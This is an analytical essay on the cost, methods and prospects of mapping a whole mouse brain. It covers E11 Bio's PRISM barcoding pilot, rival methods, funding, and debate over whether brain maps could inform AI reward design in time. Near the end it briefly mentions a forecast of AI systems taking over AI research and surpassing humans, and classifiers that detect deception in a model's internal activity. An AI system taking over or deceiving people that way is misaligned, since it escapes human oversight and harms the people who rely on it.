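Estimates of the cost of mapping one mouse brain range from $10 million to "tens of billions", mostly because they cover different things. Wellcome's dollar figures circulate mainly through other people's summaries. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports them as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, with the whole job taking up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's report and adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons with software.

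| Source | One mouse brain | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov Press, restating Wellcome | $7.2–21.3 billion | Electron microscopy and proofreading |
| Payne, adapting Wellcome | $8.1–22.1 billion | The same, plus alignment and automated tracing |
| Payne and colleagues | "tens of billions" | Tracing with current methods |
| Institute for Progress | "multi-billion-dollar" | The whole project by the conventional route |
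| Institute for Progress | nearer to $30 million | A hoped-for price with barcodes and light microscopes |
| Payne | tens of millions, perhaps $10 million | Each later brain, once someone has paid for development and microscopes |

The cost estimates for the conventional route are therefore closer than they look. "Tens of billions" describes the top of Wellcome's range, and "multi-billion" loosely describes all of it. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, an independent estimate similar to the others.

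In their essay for the Institute for Progress, Marblestone and Payne write that conventional proofreading would take "hundreds of person years". Wellcome's figure is at least a hundred times higher, a discrepancy that is harder to explain. The multi-billion-dollar price makes little sense without Wellcome's figure.

Wellcome's imaging estimate also assumes microscopes about 12 times faster than those used for the cubic millimeter of cortex. It calls for 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. The cubic millimeter took 2.5 microscope-years, so at that speed a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimeters would take roughly 1,250 microscope-years.

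### How PRISM works

E11 Bio was Convergent Research's attempt to reduce the cost of proofreading with an FRO. Payne leads the organization, which started in 2021 in Alameda, California, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*. He announced its mapping method, PRISM, in December 2024. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint posted that September, gave the full account. E11 Bio worked with three academic laboratories, including Boyden's and that of Rodriques, who co-wrote the 2020 FRO proposal with Marblestone. Rodriques and Sung Yun Park led the imaging.

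Payne and colleagues compare ordinary tracing to reading a subway map in black and white. PRISM adds colors that help distinguish one neuron from another. Researchers first inject a living mouse with a mixture of 18 harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein with a different short tag attached. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, filling it with a combination of tagged proteins that acts as a barcode. At least three weeks later, they kill the mouse and slice its brain.

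Next, the researchers embed a slice in a gel that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly, to five times its original size in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve details about 35 nanometers across in the original tissue. Antibodies that stick to particular tags make those tags visible. The researchers stain a few targets, photograph them, strip the antibodies off with heat and start again. In the pilot, they recorded 23 targets (the 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses) in 12 rounds of imaging.

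The tracing software first estimates whether neighboring points in the image belong to the same neuron. It compares the shapes in the image and the similarity of the barcodes, and joins points only when both indicate the same neuron. This produces few merges but many splits. A second program then joins nearby loose fragments that have similar barcodes, sometimes across a small gap where the signal is missing. Park and colleagues chose this order because a merged fragment has a mixed-up barcode, which makes merges harder to repair than splits.

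### How many neurons the barcodes can tell apart

Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2^18 = 262,144 possible codes, but these would be equally common only if each tag appeared in half of the cells. In the pilot, each tag appeared in about 20 percent of the labeled cells, so most cells lacked most tags and were more likely to share a code. Two random labeled cells both have a given tag with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both lack it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they match on that tag 68 percent of the time. If the tags are independent, the two cells match on all 18 with probability 0.68^18, or about 1 in 1,000.

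The real cells did somewhat worse. Among 146 labeled cell bodies, Park and colleagues found 120 codes that occurred only once, eight shared by two cells, two shared by three and one shared by four. That makes 20 matching pairs out of 10,585 possible pairs, or about 1 in 530. Most of the shared codes were in cells with only one tag.

Payne and colleagues estimate that the injected brain contained 100,000 different codes, but several neurons can share a code. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the share of cells with a unique code falls to half at about 5,000 cells. The software can tolerate many duplicates because it compares only fragments within tens of microns of each other and also uses each tag's brightness. Still, if a fragment had 100 incorrect candidate matches within that distance, the chance that at least one had the same on/off code would be about one in six.

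Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own code. That would be nearly true if each tag appeared in half of the cells. If each appeared in only 20 percent, two cells would have about a 1 in 106,000 chance of matching, and each neuron would share its code with some 660 others across the brain on average. E11 therefore needs more tags, and each tag needs to appear in closer to half of the cells.

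### What the pilot measured

Park and colleagues tested PRISM on about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter of mouse hippocampus, or about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. In their main result, the software could follow a labeled neuron about eight times further before making an error.

The detailed results are more mixed. Using barcodes in the first stage of tracing increased the error-free distance about fourfold, from 4.6 to 18 percent of the maximum possible. But the number of edits needed to correct the result, which is the work proofreaders are paid for, fell by only about half, from 1,466 to 690. In a separate test region, joining fragments by barcode raised the error-free distance from 45 to 61 percent of the maximum. Splits became much rarer, but merges, which had been very rare, became somewhat more common.

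The eightfold gain is also relative to single-color light-microscope images of the same tissue. Nobody has shown that PRISM traces neurons more accurately than the best software does with electron microscope images. Wellcome's cost estimate is based on electron microscope images, so its proofreading cost can't simply be divided by eight.

Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the volume had any tag, so about half of the neurons were missing from the tracing. That omission is acceptable for studying the shapes of some neurons, but a connectome needs nearly all of them. The team bridged small gaps in real data, but it simulated the gaps of hundreds of microns.

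The molecular results are probably the most convincing part. The software detected about 9 million synapses from the paired proteins on their two sides, at a density that matches the one found with electron microscopy. It also assigned them to traced neurons fairly accurately. Payne and Marblestone want maps with this molecular information, which standard electron microscopy doesn't supply directly.

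### From the pilot to a $30 million mouse

The 100-fold saving is a projection. In Payne's breakdown, removing all of the proofreading would still leave $1.1 billion for imaging and software, cutting the total by a factor of 7 to 20. He gets the rest by assuming that light microscopes can do the imaging for a tenth of the price and that more efficient software can cut the cost of tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. Together, these would reduce the remaining costs to between $38 million and $110 million. The pilot tested none of this, and PRISM's repeated rounds of imaging will make the imaging saving harder to achieve.

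A 100-fold saving on Payne's full estimate would also give a price of $80–220 million, well above $30 million. The $30 million target makes more sense as an average over several brains mapped with the same equipment, as in the five-brain proposal Payne wrote with Marblestone. The $10 million figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Rodriques, and the post's title includes the condition "if it eliminates proofreading".

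A human brain is about a thousand times bigger than a mouse's. If the cost of mapping grew in proportion to size, $10–30 million per mouse brain would become $10–30 billion for one human brain, several times the cost of the Human Genome Project. Forrest Collman, who worked on the cubic millimeter of cortex, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping a human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now. The Allen Institute, where he works, considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data.

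PRISM also can't ethically be used to map human brains, because its barcodes have to build up inside living neurons for weeks before the brain is removed. A human map would need another way of labeling cells, or tracing accurate enough to work without barcodes. This matters for Byrnes's version of the argument, since he would prefer human maps.

Payne's 2024 roadmap predicted a whole mouse connectome within five years, with image volume growing about tenfold each year. Growth at that rate from the pilot would reach roughly a cubic millimeter by the end of 2026. As of May 2026, E11 Bio's blog listed nothing newer than the October 2025 release of the pilot and its data. E11 may have unpublished results, but on the public evidence it is behind schedule.

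### Rival routes and the money behind them

PRISM's closest rival is LICONN, which also uses expansion and light microscopes. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and stained protein throughout the tissue to make all the cells visible. They traced neurons densely and identified molecules at synapses, which makes LICONN a more direct demonstration of connectomics than PRISM's pilot. But their volume was only about a tenth as large, and LICONN has no barcodes to correct its errors. That expansion would also turn a half-milliliter mouse brain into about two liters of gel. A US grant listed by HigherGov will fund a test of whether the method works on pieces larger than a cubic millimeter.

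E11 treats LICONN as partly a competitor, but Payne and colleagues also propose adding its kind of dense staining to PRISM, which would make the unlabeled neurons visible too. E11 most needs to demonstrate this combination.

Electron microscopy is also scaling up. A project listed under *BRAIN CONNECTS* in the grant database NIH RePORTER aims to image 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole. Jain and Lichtman mention that using X-rays to make stained tissue give off electrons could also speed up imaging. Faster imaging would help, but by Wellcome's figures it would affect only a few percent of the cost.

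Public funding has been unsteady. Several connectome teams lost federal money in 2025 because of cuts to Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The National Institutes of Health has since reissued a call for scalable mapping technology, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, according to NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*. In the $19 million effort that The Transmitter described in October 2026, Bock wants to use electron microscopy for many smaller projects that other laboratories request, instead of looking for another "Mount Everest" to map.

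The most serious competition for PRISM may come from better software. NEURD already corrects many errors in the mouse cortex data automatically, using the shapes of neurons and what biologists know about them. If programs like it could do nearly all the proofreading on ordinary electron microscope images, barcodes would save much less money, though researchers would still need some way to add the molecular labels.

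## 2025 to 2026: what a whole-brain map could tell AI researchers, and when

In December 2025 Patel asked Marblestone why a connectome would explain intelligence any better than full access to a language model has. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it, yet researchers have explained only a few simple circuits and still can't say why the model is intelligent. A connectome is a less precise record of a messier system.

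Marblestone replied that researchers already understand language models in a useful sense, because they know the architecture, learning rule, starting weights, data and loss function. He wants the same description of the brain. He isn't trying to explain how particular neurons come to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and he doesn't expect anyone to work that out. He cited an argument by Konrad Kording and Timothy Lillicrap that a network trained to predict something very complicated will itself be too complicated to summarize, even if its training recipe is short.

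Patel objected that engineers know the recipe for a language model because they wrote it, and that looking at a connectome is like looking at the model's weights. But a whole-brain map would also include the equivalent of the training code, unlabeled and mixed in with the weights, a point Marblestone left mostly implicit. A language model's loss function and training code are stored separately from its weights. In a brain, the circuits that generate training signals are made of neurons, in the same tissue as everything the animal has learned.

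This answers about half of the objection, since it shows that the information is in the tissue but not that anyone could recognize it. Marblestone's claim on the second point is fairly modest. He thinks of a connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" on theories that people already have.

### What wiring could settle

Marblestone would like answers to some very basic open questions, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are and whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas in the same way as to visual areas. Researchers now design a separate experiment for each such question, but a single map could answer many of them at once.

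Learning rules are harder to infer from a map because different rules can produce the same connection strength. Suppose a connection's strength, *w*, starts at 0 and its best value is 1. One rule gives the connection its own error signal, so that *w* moves halfway to 1 at each step, reaching 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Another rule changes *w* at random and keeps the change only if a general reward signal shows that performance improved. Both rules bring *w* close to 1, so a map made afterward would show the same strong synapse.

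In a large network, the error-based rule needs pathways that bring each neuron information about its own error, while the trial-and-error rule needs only one signal broadcast to all neurons. A map could show whether suitable pathways exist, but it would take an experiment to show what they carry.

Marblestone also wants to know how the cortex makes inferences. A language model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. He suspects that any area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, which he calls omnidirectional inference. One way to do this is with an energy-based model, which assigns each combination of variables *x* an energy *E*(*x*) and treats low-energy combinations as likely, with *p*(*x*) proportional to e^(−*E*(*x*)). The system holds the known variables fixed and searches for likely values of the rest. The alternative is amortized inference,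 in which a network learns to go from observation to answer without searching. The classic energy-based network, the Boltzmann machine, has connections of equal strength in both directions between each pair of units. Researchers could use a map to check for that symmetry, but looser energy-based models don't require it, so its absence would rule out only that design.

There is some direct evidence that finished wiring does not reliably reveal the learning rule that produced it. A 2025 conference abstract by Jan-Erik Huehne and colleagues, listed in World Wide's *Plasticity rules*, describes "structural degeneracy", in which distinct learning rules produce circuits with similar connectivity. The brain may also use more than one rule. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes work that imaged individual synapses during learning and found that a single neuron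 follows different rules in different regions. A static map could not have shown this, but because it records where on a neuron each synapse sits, researchers could use it to see how widely a known pattern might apply.

Meridial, a newer FRO founded by Mehmet Fisek in London, is working on the missing measurements. It launched in April 2026 with £14 million from ARIA. According to Convergent Research (2026), it is building a microscope platform to map synaptic connections in living animals and follow them over long periods, across local and long-range circuits. That is much closer to what a theory of learning needs, because researchers could watch a connection change instead of guessing from its final state. They would also need to know what the neurons on both sides were doing at the time. Meridial's stated aim, according to Convergent Research's *Meridial*, is better drug development for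 disorders of the central nervous system, which has little to do with AI.

Marblestone mentioned one use of brain data in AI that requires recordings of brain activity but not a connectome. An image classifier normally learns only from labels such as "cat" or "dog". Engineers could add a second task, predicting a person's neural activity when looking at the same picture. The total error would then be *L*(label) + λ·*L*(brain), where λ sets how much the brain data count. This might lead the classifier to represent cats and dogs more as people do and to make fewer strange mistakes. The obstacle is that brain recordings are expensive compared with labels.

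### A worm, a fly and a microprocessor

Skeptics of wiring maps usually cite the roundworm *C. elegans*. Mapping its 302 neurons took over ten years in the 1970s and 80s, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, and nobody has yet used the map to build a simulation that convincingly behaves like a worm, because the map leaves out too much. It shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or how each cell responds to its input. Worm neurons also signal with neuropeptides outside synapses, and researchers didn't publish maps of that second network until 2023, according to The Transmitter's review of the year.

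Molecular annotation would fill part of this gap. A map that showed which cells make a given peptide and which have its receptor would improve on the original worm diagram. The PRISM pilot stained only five synaptic proteins, so E11 Bio is still far from producing such a map.

The best case for optimism is the fruit fly's visual system. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a model of the fly's motion pathways, with 64 cell types connected as in the connectome. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons or the strengths of the synapses, so they left those as free parameters and adjusted them with standard deep-learning methods until the network could detect motion. The simulated neurons then behaved much like real ones, matching measurements from 26 earlier studies that were not used in training.

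The modelers had to tell the network what the circuit was for, as well as how it was wired. Turaga's abstract for a May 2024 seminar, listed by World Wide, understates this by describing the method as predicting activity "using only measurements of its connectivity". Specifying the task was easy because biologists had studied fly motion vision for decades. For an obscure nucleus in the hypothalamus, nobody would know what task to give the model. Marblestone hopes to use maps to discover the brain's training signals, but in this work the researchers supplied the training signal themselves.

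The fly result still fits Byrnes's view that maps would help most with innate circuits, because fly motion detection depends mostly on innate wiring, with the same cell types repeated across the visual field.

Eric Jonas and Kording, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Marblestone, tested neuroscience's methods on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they used the complete wiring of a 3,510-transistor chip from an early home computer to simulate it running three video games, including Donkey Kong. They disabled transistors one by one, recorded transistor activity and searched the wiring for patterns. Some transistors were essential for one game but not the others, from which a careless reader could conclude that certain transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong. An algorithm that looks for cell types in connectomes sorted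 the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. None of these methods produced an explanation close to the one in an engineering textbook.

The chip's wiring was enough to simulate it, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, but the simulation didn't explain how the chip works. Researchers can't even simulate the worm from its wiring, though cell-type labels and recordings could help with that. Explaining the chip requires the right concepts, such as "register" or "instruction", which more data won't supply.

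Marblestone's bet is that AI has already provided the right concepts. He points out that neural networks trained on ordinary photographs predict activity in the visual system better than neuroscience's own models do, and that dopamine neurons seem to follow an equation from reinforcement learning. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki disagrees, arguing that terms borrowed from psychology and AI are inventions that may not match anything in the brain. Marblestone would fund both approaches. Connectomics specialists also disagree about what a map would reveal. The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections* reports that Payne joined a panel on that question at a neuroscience conference. A speaker in the Brain Inspired transcript calls the community "very divided" over whether a map would reveal memories or even the algorithm.

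### Safety research or capabilities research

If maps revealed the cortex's learning rules, people trying to build more powerful AI might benefit first. This is a problem for anyone who presents connectomics mainly as safety research, and the 2025 arguments don't resolve it.

Marblestone's defense, which he attributes to Byrnes, is that a machine needs far fewer innate drives to be intelligent than to be decent. Curiosity and some interest in others may be enough for intelligence. Most of the detail in the steering subsystem would therefore matter only for alignment. That is a reasonable argument about the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it doesn't cover the cortex, and he wants both. He told Patel that neuroscience could explain why the brain uses so little energy, and that a few billion dollars is a small price beside the trillions going into AI chips. He also wondered whether a company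 could raise money by linking connectomics to AI. Investors in such a company would presumably be paying for capabilities. (He tried to interest people in AI seven or eight years earlier, without much luck.)

A program designed for safety would start with the steering subsystem, as Byrnes argued in 2023. Marblestone wants a map of the human steering subsystem. Byrnes estimates that it makes up less than a tenth of the brain, so mapping it would cost less than $1–3 billion if a whole human brain could be mapped for the hoped-for $10–30 billion. But PRISM's barcodes can't go into living people, and mapping those regions alone would mean cutting the long fibers that connect them to the cortex and striatum, which Thought Assessors, if they exist, depend on.

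### The plan for five brains

In their August 2025 Institute for Progress essay, Marblestone and Payne proposed the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, an FRO under the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with $150 million over five years. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and storage, and $100 million would pay for staff, supplies and computing.

It would map five brains from four species and publish the results openly. The brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. The essay miscounts these as five species. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are territorial and more closely related to primates than the others are, and naked mole-rats live in colonies with a breeding queen, somewhat like bees. Circuits they all share might be basic to mammalian reward, and the differences might help explain why one species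 is more cooperative than another.

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install microscopes, test sample preparation and release images of about 10 cubic millimeters |
| 2 | Deliver a complete male mouse connectome with major neurotransmitters and cell types |
| 3 | Label reward circuits and release an online viewer that AI labs can query |
| 4 | Add three more species and hold a public event for alignment researchers to look for steering circuits |
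| 5 | Finish the datasets, open the facility to outside users and plan follow-up work with other agencies |

Five brains at the hoped-for $30 million each would use up the whole $150 million budget, leaving nothing for delays. The tree shrew brain strains the budget further because it weighs about 3 grams, six or seven times as much as a mouse's. The five brains together contain roughly as much tissue as ten mouse brains, which leaves about $15 million for each mouse-sized volume. Marblestone and Payne expect later brains to be much cheaper because the team would reuse the same equipment. That is plausible for the microscopes, but computing and staff time grow with the amount of tissue.

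The schedule is harder to believe. The first-year volume is about a thousand times that of the PRISM pilot. An electron-microscopy project with the same goal began in 2023, according to the Allen Institute's *NIH BRAIN Initiative-funded research will lay the groundwork to map entire brains*. The initiative would then have to go from 10 to about 500 cubic millimeters in a single year, and trace all of it. Even if the method works, a delay of a year or two seems likely. The milestones also give no date for the female mouse.

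With only one brain mapped per species, a circuit difference between a vole and a mouse could come from the species, the individual or its upbringing. A difference involving hundreds of cells of an innate type would probably reflect the species, but confirming subtler differences would require mapping more animals.

The order of the work also matters for safety. The plan would deliver a map of the whole mouse brain, cortex included, in the second year and the special labeling of reward circuits in the third. The essay lists energy-efficient, brain-inspired chips among the benefits. The plan is sensible for neuroscience, but it doesn't follow the order Byrnes wanted.

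### Who has paid for it

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress or the NSF had funded the initiative. Marblestone told Patel that the NSF's Tech Labs program might support a lab to map the mouse brain. The NSF announced the program on December 12, 2025, according to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative*. It has since become X-Labs, and the NSF plans to invest up to $1.5 billion in it over a decade.

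None of the five topics X-Labs has named is brain mapping; they include quantum systems, computing at the limits of physics and "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". A team could perhaps propose a connectomics microscope under "Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging", but the NSF wants teams to go beyond "publications and datasets" and produce technology that private investors will want to scale up. A connectome is a dataset, and Marblestone and Payne argue for public money because they expect no private investor to pay for an open one. E11's mapping method would fit X-Labs better than the map itself.

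NSF's X-Labs program had listed no winners by December 3. Its first phase was due to start that month and give each team up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Even a connectomics team that won funding would therefore spend most of 2027 planning.

Public money for mapping mouse brains has instead come from the National Institutes of Health. NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects to develop innovative technologies to map brain* lists eleven grants, including two for centers developing electron-microscope methods for the mouse brain. But the special funding Congress granted the BRAIN Initiative in 2016 runs out in 2026.

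### Whether the maps would arrive in time

Patel asked how soon advanced AI would have to arrive to make this research irrelevant. Marblestone conceded that the maps would matter little in an "AI 2027" scenario, named after a 2025 forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans within a few years. He estimated that transformative AI was around ten years away, arriving in about 2035.

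He had only a loose basis for that number. He said he hadn't worked on AI since language models took off, and he made no strong claim that they couldn't reach general intelligence. To him they seemed "weirdly different" from the brain, and he was waiting for something that looked more like it.

He and Payne suggested a more urgent timetable in an Institute for Progress essay published four months earlier. They described frontier AI as already rivaling humans at many economically critical tasks and expected AI agents to take on long, complex jobs in the coming years. They argued that the United States must have a biological blueprint for safe rewards by then, but their own five-year plan could easily miss that deadline.

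Marblestone also told Patel that AI would keep getting better at proving theorems, because a computer can check a proof, which gives the AI a perfect training signal. He thought that choosing interesting problems and inventing new concepts would be harder. If so, fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon AI will match people at everything else. But systems that are good at checkable work, including much of programming, could still speed up AI research, as they do at the start of the "AI 2027" scenario.

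The schedule is tight even on his own estimate. If the five-brain initiative began in January 2028 and met every milestone, the first mouse map would appear at the end of 2029 and the last data at the end of 2032. Researchers would then have about three years to interpret the maps, test their conclusions in animals and turn them into reward functions for AI. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, they would have only one mouse map and almost no time to study it.

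Faster AI would also speed up the mapping, since most of the cost is human proofreading, which software could take over. It would speed up the physical steps less, because animals still have to live for weeks with the barcodes and microscopes still have to scan the tissue.

The maps' usefulness also depends on what kind of AI gets built. Marblestone grants that Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety if language models are enough. Patel pointed out that researchers can already study how those models represent other people's opinions. Marblestone answered that nobody can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet, and he expects AI eventually to converge on the kind of brain-like design Byrnes describes. If so, language models could transform the economy first, and the dangerous design could come later, late enough for brain maps to inform it.

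The theory has some relevance even to language models, because developers now train them with rewards too. But engineers have less need of the brain's method for connecting rewards to learned concepts. They can train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect a concept such as deception, which is roughly what a Thought Assessor would do. They still lack a good account of which signals to reward and how to combine them. A map of the hypothalamus might help with that, if somebody can work out what its circuits compute.

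If brain-like AI comes later, language models might by then be doing much of the research on reward functions. That could make brain data more valuable, because analysis would be plentiful and measurements scarce. But the models could also find a good reward function without using brain data, which would make the maps less useful.
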